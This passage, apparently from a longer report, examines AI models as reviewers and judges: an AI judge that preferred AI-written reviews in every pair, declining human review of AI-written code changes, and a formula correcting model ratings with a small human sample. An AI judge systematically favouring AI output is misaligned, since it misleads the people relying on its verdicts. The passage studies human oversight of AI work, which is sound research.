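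An AI judge may also favour AI writing more than people do. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports on two Harvard researchers who compared 134 human reviews of academic papers with reviews by Anthropic's Claude. An OpenAI model preferred the AI review in every pair, while three former journal editors preferred it in 87% of a small sample. The editors' preference shows that the AI reviews were good, but the model's choice of the AI review every time is a reason not to trust it with close cases.

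A checker can also work from information that the writer didn't have. If the software looks up spironolactone and trimethoprim in an interaction database and gives the result to the checker, it matters much less whether either model learned in training that the two drugs together can raise potassium.

### How human review of code changed

Software companies have gone further than hospitals in using models for review, so they offer the best evidence on what people do afterwards. Programmers propose changes to a product through pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year.

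Over ten months, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

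The AI reviews replaced part of the human reviewing, and a smaller share of the remaining human reviews included comments. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the record doesn't show which.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that these measures don't cover defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions for adopting AI. A hospital has even less evidence to rely on because, unlike a bad code change, an answer can't be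 recalled once a patient has acted on it.

The decline in human review is less uniform elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI agents alone reviewed 23%, and people took part in reviewing 16%. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that review of agents' work in public projects was improving, though it was lower than for human work. Projects that merge some changes without review also seemed to choose which ones to skip. In those projects, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes.

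*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that a few heavy users account for much of the decline in human review. In public AI research projects, people reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes, and the rate for changes written with AI was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. For contributors who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate was below 30%. An organisation that adds a model to its review should therefore watch the people with the largest queues, because an average can hide what is happening to them.

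### Correcting a model's ratings with a small human sample

People can also use their limited reading time to measure how wrong a model's ratings are. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage estimator, a formula that combines many model ratings with a few human ones. The model rates every answer, and a person then rates a random sample of them.

Suppose a model scores 2,000 chatbot replies for quality from 1 to 5, and its average is 4.1. The pharmacologist scores a random 65 of them, and her average is 3.4. The model's average for the same 65 is 4.0, which is 0.6 points too high. Subtracting 0.6 from 4.1 gives a corrected average of 3.5 for all 2,000.

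The pharmacologist's scores alone would have given 3.4. The model scored the 65 replies slightly lower than the rest, which moves the estimate up to 3.5. If the model is a poor judge, the estimate is less precise but still sound, because the organisation drew the sample itself and knows each reply's chance of being in it.

The number of human readings depends on how well the model's ratings predict the human ones. Rearranged, Kim's formula is

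n = n\* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n\*/N)

Here n\* is the number of human readings needed without a model, N is the number of answers the model rates, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. With n\* = 200, N = 2,000 and R² = 0.7, the number of human readings needed with the model, n, is 60 / 0.93, or about 65. At 28 seconds per reading, the pharmacologist would need half an hour instead of an hour and a half. Having the model rate more answers helps less and less, and in this example the number of human readings can never fall below 60.

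The same formula shows that a judge can screen well and still be poor for measurement. Afrasyab's judge caught every unsafe answer in the set of 120, but it flagged so many safe ones that its R² was only about 0.09. With that judge, the pharmacologist would still have to read about 184 answers, down from 200.

If a model predicts human ratings well on some subjects and badly on others, people can read more outputs on the subjects it predicts badly. Kim calculates that this cuts the number of human readings by up to 12.9% when the model's accuracy differs greatly between subjects, but by barely 2% when it differs moderately.

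The method corrects an average but not the individual wrong ratings, so it can't stop the spironolactone reply from going out. It also works badly for rare dangers. If 1 answer in 100 is unsafe, a sample of 65 will contain no unsafe answers about half the time. R² has to be estimated in a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, the organisation will plan too few human readings.

Kim also assumes that the human ratings are right. If the three psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers each rated the sample, the same model would receive three different corrections. A reviewer who filled in the form from a template, as the physician whom Afrasyab excluded did, would add a large error to the estimate for all 2,000 replies after reviewing only 65 of them.
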